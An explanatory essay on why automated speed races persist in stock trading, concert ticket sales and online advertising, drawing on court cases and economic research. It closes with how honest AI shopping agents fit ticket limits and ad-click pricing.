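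Even in that 1%, the fast firms have to outbid each other. Four of them want the 1,000 shares on offer at $100.01, and all four know the shares are worth $100.11. A bid of $100.05 loses to a bid of $100.08, so competition pushes the price close to $100.11, and the market maker gets roughly what the shares are worth. An application deadline has a similar effect in hiring. If an employer reads nothing until the closing date, a program that applies within seconds of the advertisement has no advantage over a person who takes a week.

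Batching has drawbacks too. *Comparing Market Mechanism Efficiencies* (2026) points out that all traders have to wait for the auction, including those harmed by delay, and can't be sure that their orders will go through. Even a tenth of a second, too short for a person to notice, might matter to a program that needs to buy in one market and sell in another at the same moment. The best interval is also uncertain. *Optimal Rebate Design* (2025) describes a study by Jusselin and colleagues, who calculated the best interval from data on the European exchange Euronext and concluded that auctions often work better than continuous books. But longer intervals can be worse for the firms making the offers. Blockchains already process trades in blocks, and research cited in *How Much Screening Buys a Second?* (2026) found that faster blocks reduce those firms' losses.

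### What happened in Taiwan and Europe

The best test of batch auctions comes from the Taiwan Stock Exchange, which held an auction every five seconds until it switched to continuous trading in March 2020. *On the Effects of Continuous Trading* (Indriawan, Pascual and Shkilko, 2021) compares the exchange's 100 largest stocks with Korean stocks before and after the switch. Market makers' losses from trading at out-of-date prices rose substantially, as the theory predicts. The rest of the trading cost, which covers market makers' other expenses and their profits, fell by less, so investors paid more overall. In shares that traded less often, the two changes cancelled out. Trading volume rose, probably because of latency arbitrage, and prices became no more accurate overall.

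Citadel Securities' *Continuous Trading vs Frequent Batch Auction* (2022) compared Taiwan with Hong Kong instead and reported narrower spreads and more stable prices after the switch. Citadel Securities, a leading high-frequency trader, has a stake in continuous trading. The switch came at the start of the pandemic, so either comparison could mislead if the two markets reacted to the pandemic differently. Auctions also have no spread in the ordinary sense, so Indriawan and colleagues had to infer one from the best unfilled orders. Their result deserves more weight because it held over several periods, including some well away from March 2020. It is less clear how far their result applies to the proposal by Cramton and colleagues, whose auctions would be fifty times as frequent.

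In Europe, batch auctions run alongside continuous trading. The European Union's securities regulator, ESMA (2026), found that these auctions gained business between 2022 and 2025 while continuous trading on visible order books declined. On the main regulated exchanges, continuous trading fell from about 35% of turnover to 27%, according to Better Finance (2026), an investors' association. Periodic auctions made up 13% of share trading in Europe, the Middle East and Africa in April 2026, according to the trading firm Virtu's *EU Market Structure Monthly* (2026).

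Escaping snipers is only one possible reason for this growth. *Evolution of Market Microstructure in the Age of AI* (2026) notes that auctions became popular after EU rules capped trading in "dark pools", where orders stay hidden until they trade. Some traders may have wanted another place to trade away from the main order book.

### Speed bumps

An exchange can also keep continuous trading but delay orders. IEX, an American exchange, sends every incoming order through a 38-mile coil of fibre-optic cable, which adds 350 microseconds. Suppose a share's price rises on another exchange and a sniper sends IEX an order to buy at the old price. While the order is in the coil, IEX's software detects the change and cancels or reprices the offer the sniper was trying to take. Price data takes between 185 and 341 microseconds to travel between the exchanges' data centres in New Jersey, so the delay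 is just long enough. Market makers' messages go through the coil too, so the delay would achieve little without the software.

In September 2025 the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the American regulator, allowed IEX to use this method for options, which are contracts giving the holder the right to buy or sell a share at a set price. Citadel Securities went to court to stop it and lost in May 2026. In *Citadel Securities LLC versus U.S. Securities and Exchange Commission*, Judge Rosenbaum (2026) explained the regulator's view that sniping is especially serious in options. American exchanges list about 11,000 shares but 1.5 million options, and when one share price changes, market makers may have to update hundreds or thousands of offers. The opinion also states that investors lose more than $5 billion a year to latency arbitrage, but the estimate behind that figure is much less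 certain than the opinion's wording suggests. Bloomberg Law's *Citadel Securities Loses Court Fight Over New IEX Options Venue* (2026) reported that the ruling cleared the way for a launch later in the year.

### Why exchanges leave the race alone

Budish, Lee and Shim (2024), in *A Theory of Stock Exchange Competition and Innovation*, asked why the large exchanges haven't adopted a remedy economists have recommended for years. Part of the reason is that American exchanges earn several times as much from selling speed, in the form of faster data feeds and space for traders' computers next to their own, as from trading fees. Those fees average $0.0001 per share for each side, so a buyer of 1,000 shares pays ten cents. Budish and colleagues estimate that the three main exchange groups made between $675 million and $790 million from selling speed in 2015, and between $1.3 billion and $1.5 billion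 in 2022 if sales grew by 10% a year. Competitors can't undercut an exchange on these sales because, for example, only Nasdaq can rent out space beside Nasdaq's computers.

In their model, an exchange that switched to batch auctions alone would do very well, because its market makers wouldn't have to charge investors for the cost of sniping. They could offer better prices, which would attract more orders. But other exchanges could copy the design. Competition would then push trading fees to zero, and no one would have a reason to buy speed, so all the exchanges would earn less than they do now. If each exchange expects the others to copy the design quickly, they can all be better off keeping the present rule.

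The record fits this account fairly well. In 2017 the Chicago Stock Exchange, which had very little business and little speed revenue to lose, made the one proposal that would have dealt with latency arbitrage completely. It proposed a speed bump that treated snipers and market makers differently. Larger exchanges objected, and in 2018 the plan was withdrawn by the owner of the New York Stock Exchange, which had bought the Chicago exchange. When Taiwan's exchange abandoned auctions, it gained trading volume, which exchanges charge for. European exchanges have added auctions but kept the continuous books that make speed worth buying.

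Budish and colleagues think a regulator could break the deadlock without forcing every exchange to change. One or two years in which nobody else could copy the design might be enough to persuade a first exchange to adopt it. Their model relies on American rules that stop exchanges from trading at a worse price than another exchange is offering. These rules help a new exchange with better prices attract orders. The SEC has proposed to scrap them, according to PolicyRisk's *SEC Grants Itself Timeout From New Trading Rules*. If they go, a reformed exchange might find it harder to get started.

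Investors could also pay for a better exchange, since they bear the cost of the race. Budish and colleagues suggest that investors haven't done so because the loss on each trade is too small for a typical investor to care about, while the few firms that profit from the race have billions of dollars a year to protect.

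## Why have ticket bots survived a decade of bans?

Ticket resellers profit from prices that artists set too low on purpose, whereas snipers in the stock market profit from prices that are wrong for a few thousandths of a second. In 2016 the United States banned the use of software to get around ticket limits, and Pearson's *Examples of rent seeking in economic theory* dates similar bans to 2017 in Britain and 2022 in the European Union. Bots still buy tickets, mainly because the bans made the profit riskier but no smaller.

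### What an extra account is worth

Suppose a concert ticket costs $100, the same seat resells for $250, and each customer may buy four. Resale sites charge a fee, which Bhave and Budish (2017), in *Primary-Market Auctions for Event Tickets*, put at about 20–25% of the resale price. At 20%, a reseller receives $200 for each ticket and makes $100, or $400 for an account that gets all four. The limit hardly affects a fan who wants two seats, and a reseller can get around it by opening more accounts. If a hundred accounts each get four tickets, the reseller makes $40,000 from one concert.

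If the seller blocks nine of every ten of these accounts, each one is worth $40 on average, so a reseller who can open an account for $5 still opens as many as possible. Blocking 99 in 100 cuts the average to $4, and the reseller loses money. But if the seats resell for $1,000, the average is $28 even at that blocking rate, so the concerts that fans want most are the hardest to protect.

Tickets were too cheap long before computers. When Charles Dickens read from *A Christmas Carol* in New York in 1868, the $2 tickets sold out in half a day and reportedly resold for as much as $20. According to another report, someone paid a boy $30 in gold for a good place in the queue. Unlike a boy in a queue, a program can join sales all over the world at once. Bhave and Budish cite estimates that buyers resold about 5% of tickets in 2004 and 20% by 2011. According to Ticketmaster, the world's largest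 ticket seller, speculators got as many as 90% of the tickets at a few events.

Artists have reasons to charge less than they could. In the American Economic Association's *Market design and live events* (2023), Budish mentions their long relationship with their fans. The economist Gary Becker suggested that a concert that doesn't sell out loses some of its appeal. The first reason only makes sense if fans get the cheap tickets. Pascal Courty describes in *Ticket resale, bots, and the fair price ticketing curse* (2019) how an artist who sets a low price to be fair attracts resellers, and many fans end up paying those resellers the market price.

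### How resellers got past each defence

Sellers first limited how many tickets each customer could buy, so resellers opened more accounts. Sellers added tests that are easier for people than for software, such as reading distorted letters, and resellers paid low-wage workers abroad to solve them. Online queues had limited effect because a bot that reaches the front still checks out much faster than a person. Ticketmaster then introduced Verified Fan, which has people register before a sale, and later reported that bots were attacking the registration system. Ticketmaster now also checks identities and blocks suspicious accounts before tickets go on sale.

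Accounts used to get around ticket limits are hard to detect individually. MyChesCo's *FTC Targets Ticket Broker Over Bulk Buying Tactics* describes allegations that Elite Events, a ticket broker (professional reseller), used 75 accounts to buy 277 tickets to a Metallica concert with a six-ticket limit. That averages fewer than four tickets per account, so each account could have passed for an ordinary fan's.

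Stricter checks also turn away fans. Suppose 100,000 fans and 1,000 reseller accounts join a sale, and a check blocks 95% of the reseller accounts but also 2% of the fans by mistake. It stops 950 reseller accounts and 2,000 fans. The 50 reseller accounts that get through can still make $20,000.

Ticketmaster says it has spent more than $1 billion fighting ticket scalping since 2010 and blocked nearly 260 million bot attempts a day in 2025 (Houghton, 2026, *Live Nation filing calls FTC suit "perversion" of Bots Act*). The number of blocked attempts shows how hard resellers are trying, but not how many tickets they get, because a failed attempt costs them almost nothing.

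### A law with few cases

The Better Online Ticket Sales (BOTS) Act of 2016 makes it illegal to get around the controls that enforce a seller's ticket limits, or to sell tickets obtained that way. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the American consumer-protection agency, enforces the law. Fines can reach $53,000 per violation, according to WSOC-TV's *US government tries to crack down on alleged resale ticket schemes* (2026). Even a 1-in-130 chance of paying that much would outweigh a broker's profit from an account worth $400.

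For years, brokers had little reason to expect even that. The FTC brought its first cases in January 2021, accusing three brokers of buying more than 150,000 tickets. In 2025, TheWrap's *Feds Sue Maryland Ticket Reseller Over Price-Gouging Scheme* still described the law as rarely enforced. In March of that year, the White House ordered the FTC to make enforcement a priority, as Bloomberg Government's *FTC Scrutinizes Ticketmaster Efforts to Stop Resale Bots* reported, and more cases followed. The broker accused over the Metallica tickets agreed in July 2026 to pay $300,000, according to Law360's *Ticket Broker Pays $300K To Settle Concert Resale Claims*.

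In August 2025 the FTC sued Key Investment Group, a Maryland broker. The company allegedly spent nearly $57 million on at least 379,776 tickets in 14 months (Atlanta Journal-Constitution, 2025) and took in about $64 million from resale (Music Business Worldwide, *Trump targets scalpers*). Key disputes the claims and calls its practices lawful and standard in the industry.

In October 2026, the Justice Department and the FTC brought a much larger suit, accusing REPS & Company, a San Diego broker, of using thousands of accounts to get past ticket limits. According to *Broker Sued for Allegedly Buying 18.5 Million Concert Tickets for Resale Purposes* (Alston, 2026), the government alleges that REPS spent more than $1.3 billion on tickets to at least 83,000 events and made nearly $121 million by reselling them. Two days after the government announced the suit, REPS had not responded publicly.

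If these figures are right, profits vary widely between concerts. The government alleges that REPS used about 1,300 accounts to buy 7,624 tickets to one Beyoncé show and made $833,323 (Giacomazzo, 2026, *Ticket Broker Used 1,300 Accounts to Make $833K Off One Beyoncé Concert*). That is about $109 per ticket and $641 per account. The alleged total profit of $121 million averages only about $6.50 across all 18.5 million tickets, though that figure may not cover every event. Key's alleged margin, before other expenses, was about $18 per ticket.

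Thin average margins suggest that brokers buy many tickets worth little more than face value, or lose money on some and make it back on others. Better defences or a few more fines might therefore drive brokers away from ordinary concerts, but they would still have good reason to keep trying to buy tickets for shows like Beyoncé's.

### Do the platforms want the bots gone?

According to *How to Save Audiences $11 Billion on Live Events* (Shearer, 2026), Ticketmaster controls about 80% of major concert venues' original online ticket sales. It also runs a resale marketplace. Suppose a platform like this keeps 20% of the price every time a ticket is sold. The table shows where the money goes for a seat with a face value of $100 and a market price of $250.

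| How the ticket reaches the fan who uses it | That fan pays | Artist receives | Reseller's profit | Platform's fees |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sold for $100, then resold for $250 | $250 | $80 | $100 | $70 |
| Sold directly for $250 | $250 | $200 | $0 | $50 |
| Sold for $100, with no resale | $100 | $80 | $0 | $20 |

The platform earns most when a reseller buys the ticket and resells it on the platform's own marketplace. If the ticket resells on a competitor's site, the platform earns only $20. Bhave and Budish suggest that Ticketmaster may find it more profitable to share brokers' rents than to eliminate them. Stock exchanges that sell fast data feeds to traders have a similar reason not to end the speed race among those traders.

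The FTC and seven states sued Ticketmaster and its owner, Live Nation, in September 2025. They allege that executives deliberately avoided stronger measures against bots, gave brokers software that helped them manage resale, and collected fees on both sales of the same ticket. *Ticketmaster Must Face FTC Ticket Resale Lawsuit Judge Rules* (Houghton, 2026) reports that a federal judge refused to dismiss the case in September 2026. The ruling lets the FTC demand internal documents and prepare for a possible trial, but it does not mean the allegations are true. Ticketmaster called the suit "misguided".

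In its formal answer the next month, Live Nation denied wrongdoing and argued that Congress wrote the law to protect ticket sellers from scalpers. It also warned that punishing sellers whenever a broker gets past their ticket limits would encourage sellers to set no limits, since they couldn't then be liable. This is a good argument against holding sellers responsible for every bot that gets through, but a weaker answer to the claim that Ticketmaster knew what brokers were doing and helped them, which the FTC still has to prove. The fees gave Ticketmaster a motive to help them, but the company also depends on artists and venues, many of whom hate scalpers.

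### Selling at the market price

Ticketmaster once tried to take away resellers' profit by letting artists auction their best seats, starting in 2003. Higher bidders got better seats and paid what they had bid, so a fast program had no advantage over a fan who took a day to decide.

Bhave and Budish compared auction prices from 576 concerts in 2007 with eBay resale prices for seats in the same rows. The seats had an average face value of $145 and resold for $136 more. Auction prices were within about $6 of resale prices on average. The most experienced 1% of bidders, who were probably brokers, still made $19 per ticket, but that may be no more than a fair return for their time and risk. Auctioning the seats roughly doubled performers' revenue from them. The auctions covered only the best seats, where underpricing tends to be worst, so the gains on cheaper seats would probably have been smaller.

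Artists gave up the auctions anyway, and Bhave and Budish found almost none after 2011. They suspect that fans prefer the simplicity of a fixed price and that many people find ticket auctions distasteful. Auctions also hurt fans who would have been lucky enough to get a ticket at the fixed price. In the earlier example, such a fan has to pay $250 instead of $100, and can blame the artist.

Some sellers now get closer to the market price without an auction. By 2017 all 30 major-league baseball teams charged more for popular games. The musical *Hamilton* sold some seats for $895, a price based on resale prices. It also sold 46 seats a night by lottery for $10 each, with no resale allowed.

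### Capping the resale price

A resale price cap prevents resellers from charging high prices without changing the artist's low price. If nobody may resell a ticket for more than 10% above face value, the $100 ticket resells for at most $110. After the 20% fee, the reseller gets $88 and loses $12, and opening more accounts adds to the loss.

Ireland, France, Italy and Japan are among the countries that ban resale above face value, according to Shearer, and Ontario recently did the same. Vermont and Washington, DC, adopted 10% caps in 2026. Britain was still considering a cap in August 2026, nine years after it banned bots.

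A resale price cap is harder to enforce than to pass, because some fans would still pay $250 and resellers would still want to sell to them. Shearer proposes making resale sites liable for sales above the cap, and thinks critics exaggerate the danger of fraud on less secure sites, partly because digital tickets have become harder to counterfeit.

Caps also reduce the benefits of resale, which can move tickets to people who value them more. Leslie and Sorensen (2014), in *Resale and Rent-Seeking*, estimated from sales data for major rock concerts that resale raised the total value people got from the tickets by 5% on average. The cost of reselling, and the extra effort fans and brokers put into getting cheap tickets in the first place, used up a third of that gain. Buyers resold only about one ticket in twenty at the time, so both the gain and the waste may be larger now.

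Value here means willingness to pay, and Shearer objects that a rich casual fan can outbid a poor devoted one. He estimates that Americans lose $4.9 billion a year when brokers sell above face value and save $414 million when they sell below it. Shearer is an advocate, but the defenders of resale have interests too. Berry (2026), in *Testimony of Brian Berry*, told a Senate subcommittee that resale markets play a "vital role" in live events. He was speaking for StubHub, SeatGeek and other marketplaces that a cap would hurt. By Leslie and Sorensen's figures, banning resale altogether would lose a little over 3% of the tickets' value. That loss seems acceptable if it lets fans keep money that now goes to brokers, though a cap that people easily evade would benefit fans much less.

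### Drawing lots

Even a perfect cap on resale prices wouldn't stop the race to be first, because a fan who would pay $250 still gains $150 by getting the ticket for $100. A lottery would stop it, because if the seller collects requests for a week and then picks winners at random, nobody gains by arriving a second earlier. Batch auctions in finance work similarly.

Extra accounts still help resellers in a lottery. If 9,000 fans and 1,000 reseller accounts enter, the resellers can expect a tenth of the tickets, and with 9,000 accounts they can expect half.

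Rustamdjan Hakimov, C.-Philipp Heller, Dorothea Kübler and Morimitsu Kurino dealt with both problems in *How to Avoid Black Markets for Appointments with Online Booking Systems* (2021). They studied free appointments at public offices, such as visa interviews, which scalpers in many countries book and sell. Because the offices check names, a scalper books a slot under a false name, waits for a customer, then cancels and immediately rebooks it in the customer's name. Under their proposed system, the office collects requests for slots over a period and allocates them by lottery, and any cancelled slot goes into the next draw. A scalper can no longer pass a slot to a customer, only enter the customer's name in the draw, which the customer can do for free. In laboratory experiments, scalping was profitable under first-come, first-served booking when demand was high, but not under the lottery.

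The same method would work for concerts only if tickets carried names and fans returned unwanted ones to the seller instead of transferring them privately. Miley Cyrus's 2009 tour came close to this by tying each ticket to a credit card that the buyer had to bring to the concert. Tickets for her previous tour, in 2007, had a face value of at most $64, but some went for more than $2,000 on resale sites. A ban on resale can leave seats empty, as it did at the 2012 London Olympics, when corporate sponsors found at the last minute that they couldn't use their tickets. Refunds for returned tickets would help fill those seats. Resale companies have opposed restrictions on resale, and eBay and StubHub helped fund a lobbying group that wants to make non-transferable tickets illegal.

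### When the bot works for a fan

Ordinary fans are starting to use software too. PYMNTS's *Concert Fans Put AI in Charge of the Tickets Search* (2026) describes fans who ask AI to find seats instead of scrolling through hundreds of listings. Ticket sellers have welcomed this. Schwenger's *Ticketmaster wird erster Musikpartner für Metas KI-Agenten* (2026) reports that in September 2026 Ticketmaster became the first music partner of Muse, Meta's personal AI agent, which helps fans discover events. Chambers's 2026 *Machine shall talk to machine …. And in other news (06.11.26)* lists similar launches by SeatGeek and StubHub in ChatGPT, and by StubHub on Claude.

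ConductAtlas (2026), which tracks companies' terms of use, lists a ban on automated purchasing in Ticketmaster's terms. Attractions such as zoos and museums are more permissive. blooloop's *How Gateway Ticketing Systems is putting live ticket inventory into agentic commerce* (2026) describes a system that lets people find and buy attraction tickets through AI platforms. A zoo has little reason to care whether a program bought a ticket, because nobody can make much money by reselling one that is still on sale.

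In a sale that lasts a few minutes, an AI agent buying two seats for a fan can look just like a reseller's bot. It might break the BOTS Act if it bypasses a control that enforces the seller's purchase limits or ordering rules. DataDome, which sells bot protection, suggests letting "authorized agents" into the queue and describes payment systems that cap what an agent may spend. A spending cap protects fans from their agents' mistakes, but a reseller could authorise a thousand agents with modest caps, so the seller still needs to know that each agent works for a different person.

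Honest agents could also start a race. Fans whose agents buy instantly would get seats ahead of other fans, but once everyone had such an agent, their chances would be the same as before. In a lottery with one entry per person, an agent could fill in the form for a fan but couldn't improve the fan's chances.

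## Why does ad fraud persist when everyone knows about it?

An advertiser may never find out that a bot clicked its ad, whereas a fan who loses a ticket to a bot knows the ticket is gone. Still, advertisers have long known about the problem in general, and in 2006 Google paid $90 million to settle a lawsuit over fake clicks. The fraud continues partly because informed advertisers can pass its cost on to honest websites, and partly because the companies best placed to stop it also earn money from the fake clicks they miss.

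### Who pays whom

Suppose a shoe company wants to advertise on news sites. It gives its budget to a buying platform, which bids for ad space on its behalf. When someone opens a news page, an exchange auctions the empty space within milliseconds, before the page finishes loading. The buying platform pays the exchange, the exchange pays the publisher, and each intermediary takes a fee. The U.S. Department of Justice's *Indictment* (2018) against eight men accused of ad fraud describes this chain and adds that ad networks often sit between the exchange and the publisher.

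Publishers commonly earn money for each view or click on an ad, so a dishonest one can earn more by having software visit its pages. Advertisers commit click fraud too. A firm may click on a competitor's ad until the competitor's budget runs out, then take the competitor's position on the page. To avoid paying for bots, many advertisers hire verification firms, such as Integral Ad Science and DoubleVerify, which try to identify visitors that aren't human.

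### Who bears the cost

Suppose a real click is worth $2 and advertisers compete until they bid that much. A platform delivers 80 real clicks and charges $160. Fraudsters then add 20 fake clicks. Advertisers who know that 20% of clicks are fake bid only $1.60, so the platform still charges $160 for the 100 clicks. If it passes all the money on, honest publishers receive $128 instead of $160, and the fraudsters get the other $32. If the platform keeps a percentage, its income doesn't change either.

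Advertisers who lower their bids to allow for fraud still pay $2 for each real click, so they lose nothing if they estimate the amount of fraud correctly. If 20 of every 100 clicks are fake but they expect only 10, they bid $1.80 per click and pay $180 for clicks worth $160. Honest publishers receive the lower bids too, just as honest job applicants are marked down when employers assume that every CV is somewhat inflated.

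A publisher that cheats bears little of the cost of its own fraud. Suppose a small website supplies 10 of the 1,000 real clicks in a network, and then adds 10 fake ones. The price of a click falls only from $2 to $1.98, and the site's income rises from $20 to $39.60. The other publishers lose the $19.60 between them. Wilbur and Zhu, in *Click Fraud*, suggest letting advertisers bid separately for each website's clicks. Advertisers who knew that half this site's clicks were fake would then bid $1 for each one, and the site would earn $20 again.

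### When the platform gains

Wilbur and Zhu model two advertisers competing for one advertising slot. The higher bidder wins and pays the loser's bid for each click, and can limit the number of clicks it will pay for. If both know how many clicks will be fake, they lower their bids in proportion and the platform earns the same as it would without fraud. Eric Schmidt, then Google's chief executive, reasoned similarly in 2006 when he said that the "perfect economic solution" was to let click fraud happen.

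Fraud does change the platform's income if advertisers are unsure how much of it to expect. When two advertisers value a slot about equally, as two hotel chains might value a search for "hotel", competition leaves the winner with little profit, so it sets a tight budget to protect itself and the platform loses revenue. When one advertiser values the slot much more, as a hotel chain might value searches for its own name, it keeps paying however many fake clicks arrive. Those clicks transfer some of its profit to the platform, which can gain by allowing a little fraud.

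The platform also can't prove that it is trying hard to stop fraud, because publishing its detection methods would teach fraudsters how to avoid them. Wilbur and Zhu therefore propose a neutral auditor who would check the methods in confidence, much as outside firms verify newspaper circulation. If the auditor also told advertisers how much fraud remained, the market would be closer to the case where everyone knows the amount, and the platform would have less to gain from leaving fraud alone. Honest publishers would still lose money to the remaining fraud.

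Mungamuru and Weis were more optimistic in *Competition and Fraud in Online Advertising Markets* (2008). In their model of publishers, ad networks and advertisers, the networks have an incentive to fight fraud aggressively. Wilbur and Zhu modelled only one platform, but they doubt that competition would solve the problem, because an advertiser that profits from clicks will probably buy them from every search engine, and no search engine can prove that its filter is better.

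### Why filters let some fraud through

Even a platform that wanted to protect honest publishers would not remove all fraud, because its filter also rejects real clicks, just as ticket sellers' checks turn away real fans. Suppose a network receives 8,000 real clicks, each worth $2, and 2,000 fake ones. A moderate filter catches 90% of the fake clicks and rejects 1% of the real ones. A strict filter catches 99% of the fake clicks but rejects 10% of the real ones. Advertisers know how many fake clicks remain and bid accordingly.

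| Filter | Real clicks rejected | Fake clicks accepted | Honest publishers earn | Fraudsters earn |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 2,000 | $12,800 | $3,200 |
| Moderate | 80 | 200 | $15,450 | $390 |
| Strict | 800 | 20 | $14,360 | $40 |

Honest publishers do best under the moderate filter, although fraudsters earn almost ten times as much under it as under the strict one. But if fake clicks cost almost nothing to make, fraudsters can send ten times as many. The moderate filter then accepts 2,000 fake clicks, and honest publishers' income falls to about $12,650, compared with about $14,010 under the strict filter. The best level of strictness therefore depends on how many fake clicks the fraudsters send.

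*An Economic Analysis of Online Ad Fraud Deterrence* (Chen, Kumar and Ray, 2026) models an ad network that chooses how strictly to filter clicks and how much to pay publishers. As detection and fraud techniques improve, the network has to filter more strictly, but it may also need to pay more, because trustworthy publishers who keep losing real clicks to the filter may otherwise leave. Expelling some of the dishonest publishers can backfire. Chen, quoted in George Mason University's *Online ad fraud is a feature, not a bug* (2026), explains that a network with fewer of them may relax its filter, which encourages the rest to commit much more fraud.

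### Methbot and 3ve

Aleksandr Zhukov ran an advertising network that promised to place ads on real websites. Between 2014 and 2016, he rented about 2,000 servers and had them load the ads on nearly blank pages instead. The servers falsely reported that the pages belonged to well-known publishers, including the *New York Times*. The advertising industry called the scheme Methbot.

According to the indictment, Zhukov's programmers made the servers look human by simulating mouse movements, starting and stopping videos, and making some of the supposed visitors appear signed in to Facebook. The group also leased hundreds of thousands of internet addresses and registered them falsely so that the servers would look like home computers. In October 2016, Zhukov found that one security firm's software did not flag the traffic, and he called the scheme "magnificent". A jury convicted him in 2021, and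 a judge sentenced him to ten years in prison, according to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Russian Cybercriminal Sentenced to 10 Years in Prison*.

The other scheme, 3ve, used real people's computers. Its operators, led by Sergey Ovsyannikov, controlled more than 1.7 million infected machines at one point and loaded advertisements on them in hidden browser windows. Ovsyannikov had earlier bought traffic from Methbot and given its programmers technical advice. His group checked more than 9.7 million internet addresses to see whether security firms had flagged them. He then told colleagues not to send flagged bots to exchanges that relied on those firms. A detection firm's list of known bots thus helped the fraudsters choose which bots to use.

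According to the indictment, 3ve took in more than $29 million between January 2016 and May 2017. Ovsyannikov and a colleague pleaded guilty (U.S. Department of Justice, *Two Kazakh Cybercriminals Plead Guilty in Global Digital Advertising Fraud*). The U.S. government later recovered $15.1 million of the proceeds from Switzerland (U.S. Department of Justice, *United States Recovers Over $15 Million from Swiss Bank Accounts*).

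### A registry of authorised sellers

Both schemes depended on lying about which website an advertisement would appear on, which the industry calls domain spoofing. *Inefficiencies in Digital Advertising Markets* (Gordon, Jerath and colleagues, 2019) describes two newspapers' tests. The *Financial Times* found 25 exchanges offering space on FT.com, although it didn't sell space through automated marketplaces. The *Guardian* bought video advertisements that were supposed to run on its own site, and 72% of them were fake. Digiday's *Study* reported on a test by a larger group of publishers, who put their losses at $3.5 million a day.

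In 2017 the IAB Tech Lab, an industry body, introduced a simple remedy called ads.txt. A publisher puts a text file on its website listing the accounts allowed to sell its advertising space. A buyer who is offered space on FT.com can check the file there and refuse if the seller's account isn't listed. Before ads.txt, buyers had no such way to check, according to *The Inventory is Dark and Full of Misinformation* (2022).

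More than 500,000 publishers adopted ads.txt within about a year. AdExchanger's *How Ads.txt Took Down 3ve, As The FBI Took Down Its Creators* cites an analysis by Google and the security firm White Ops, which found that ads.txt could have prevented 80% of 3ve's offers in early 2018. 3ve moved to smaller, less recognisable websites without the file, and some evidence suggests that fraud also moved to mobile apps, where ads.txt didn't yet work. Google had an interest in the analysis because it had helped develop ads.txt, but 3ve's move to less valuable websites suggests that ads.txt did hurt 3ve.

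The ads.txt registry spread quickly partly because it directly helped publishers, whose names spoofers were using to sell space. But it only establishes who may sell the space, so a publisher that sends bots to its own website can still list itself as an authorised seller. As *Welcome to the Dark Side* (2023) points out, ads.txt also relies on buyers and exchanges following the rules. A dishonest company that gets onto a publisher's list can sell fake space as before.

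### Testing the verification firms

Verification firms are hard to test because outsiders rarely know which visitors are bots. Adalytics' *On pre-bid bot detection and filtration* (March 2025) avoided this problem by using records from bots that visit websites for harmless purposes, such as research and security, so every visit in the data came from a bot. One of these bots, HTTP Archive, openly identifies itself and has been on the industry's list of known bots since 2013.

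IAS's tool for publishers labelled the HTTP Archive bot as human 16% of the time. It did the same for 77% of visits by another bot, URLScan, which sometimes presents itself as an ordinary browser. On one page, the tool classified a single URLScan visit 57 times, 40 times as a bot and 17 times as a human. Some websites showed ads to visitors that the tool had correctly identified as bots.

IAS and DoubleVerify disputed the findings. In a statement quoted by Campaign Asia, DoubleVerify said that a publisher can remove a bot's visit from the bill after the auction, even if nobody spotted it beforehand. The Media Rating Council, which accredits firms that measure audiences, called the findings "sensational" and unsupported by its audits, according to MediaPost's *He Said, She Said, Bot Said*. AdExchanger's *Adalytics*, a news report on the test, said it was unclear whether advertisers had paid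 for the bots' visits, but noted that advertisers pay verification firms' fees either way.

The test therefore can't show how much money advertisers lost. It also covered only one IAS tool on a selection of websites, and Adalytics works for advertisers. Still, a filter that sometimes misses bots that identify themselves probably won't do well against people like Zhukov, who spent two years making their bots look human.

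### How much money is at stake

Estimates of the total loss to ad fraud differ by billions of dollars, and some come from firms with a financial interest in the result. Cavazos (2020), for example, wrote *The Economic Cost of Bad Actors on the Internet* for CHEQ, which sells protection against fake traffic.

| Estimate | Who made it | Position in the market | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| $6.5 billion to $19 billion, reported in 2019 | Various, collected by eMarketer | Market-research firm | Gordon and colleagues |
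| $51 million a day, or about $19 billion a year, in a 2019 study | Juniper Research | Market-research firm | Adalytics |
| $35 billion in 2020 | Cavazos, for CHEQ | Seller of protection | Cavazos |
| More than $50 billion a year by 2025 (a forecast) | World Federation of Advertisers | Trade group for advertisers | Adalytics |
| Over 20% of spending, or about $136 billion in 2025 | George Mason University | University publicising its research | George Mason University |

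Gordon and colleagues warn that detection firms may exaggerate fraud to attract customers, while ad sellers may understate it to reassure theirs. Methbot is a rare case where an outside estimate can be compared with the fraudsters' own records. White Ops, the firm that exposed the scheme, estimated that Methbot could earn between $2.6 million and $5.2 million a day (Krebs on Security, 2016). But on one day in October 2016, the group recorded revenue of about $56,000 from 16 million fake views. White Ops had assumed far more views and a price of $13 per thousand, while the group earned about $3.50 per thousand.

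One day may not be typical, and White Ops was estimating what Methbot could earn, not what it did. But prosecutors put advertisers' payments for the whole scheme at just over $7 million, less than three days' revenue at White Ops's lower figure. Court records, however, understate fraud across the market because they only cover fraudsters who got caught. The money paid for fake clicks can also exceed what advertisers lose. In the earlier example, fraudsters took $32 at no loss to advertisers.

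### Visitors that are neither human nor fraudulent

All these estimates assume that a visitor is either a person or a bot worth nothing to the advertiser. AI agents that browse for real customers don't fit either description. If someone asks an agent to find running shoes and the agent clicks on an advertisement, no person has seen the advertisement, but the click could still lead to a sale.

Digiday reports that visits from the latest AI browsers look just like human visits in websites' records, and that a few advertisers have already withdrawn spending because they can't tell the two apart. The industry's baseline rule doesn't help much. The Media Rating Council's *Invalid Traffic Detection and Filtration Standards Addendum* (2020) lists non-human traffic as a reason to exclude a visit, whether or not anyone meant to deceive. Google's published definition of invalid traffic, which Adalytics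 quotes, covers clicks that may "artificially inflate an advertiser's costs" and lists robots among the examples. So an agent's click probably doesn't count if the platform detects it, but does count if the agent passes for a person.

In July 2026, the Media Rating Council's *Existing Guidance on AI Use in Media Measurement* (2026) collected the rules that already apply to AI and listed agents among the areas that need more. This is the first of two steps, and new standards will follow in the second, according to Radio Ink's *MRC Moves to Set AI Standards for Audio Measurement*. The IAB Tech Lab has also published draft guidance on how publishers can manage access by AI systems, according to TV Technology's *IAB Tech Lab Releases Guidance for Managing AI Crawlers and Bots* (2026), but managing an agent's access doesn't settle who pays for its clicks.

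DoubleVerify's chief executive, Zagorski, argues in *Advertising's Next Audience Isn't Human* that the industry should stop treating all automated visits as worthless and separate fraud from "trusted agents" acting for real people. The distinction is sensible, though DoubleVerify could presumably charge for making it. But it wouldn't determine how much an honest agent's click is worth. Suppose a shop makes $40 on each sale, and human shoppers click on 20 advertisements for every purchase. Each click is worth $2. If agents click on 100 advertisements for every purchase, each click is worth 40 cents. A shop that kept paying $2 would lose as much as if 80% of its clicks were fake, even though every agent was acting for a real customer.

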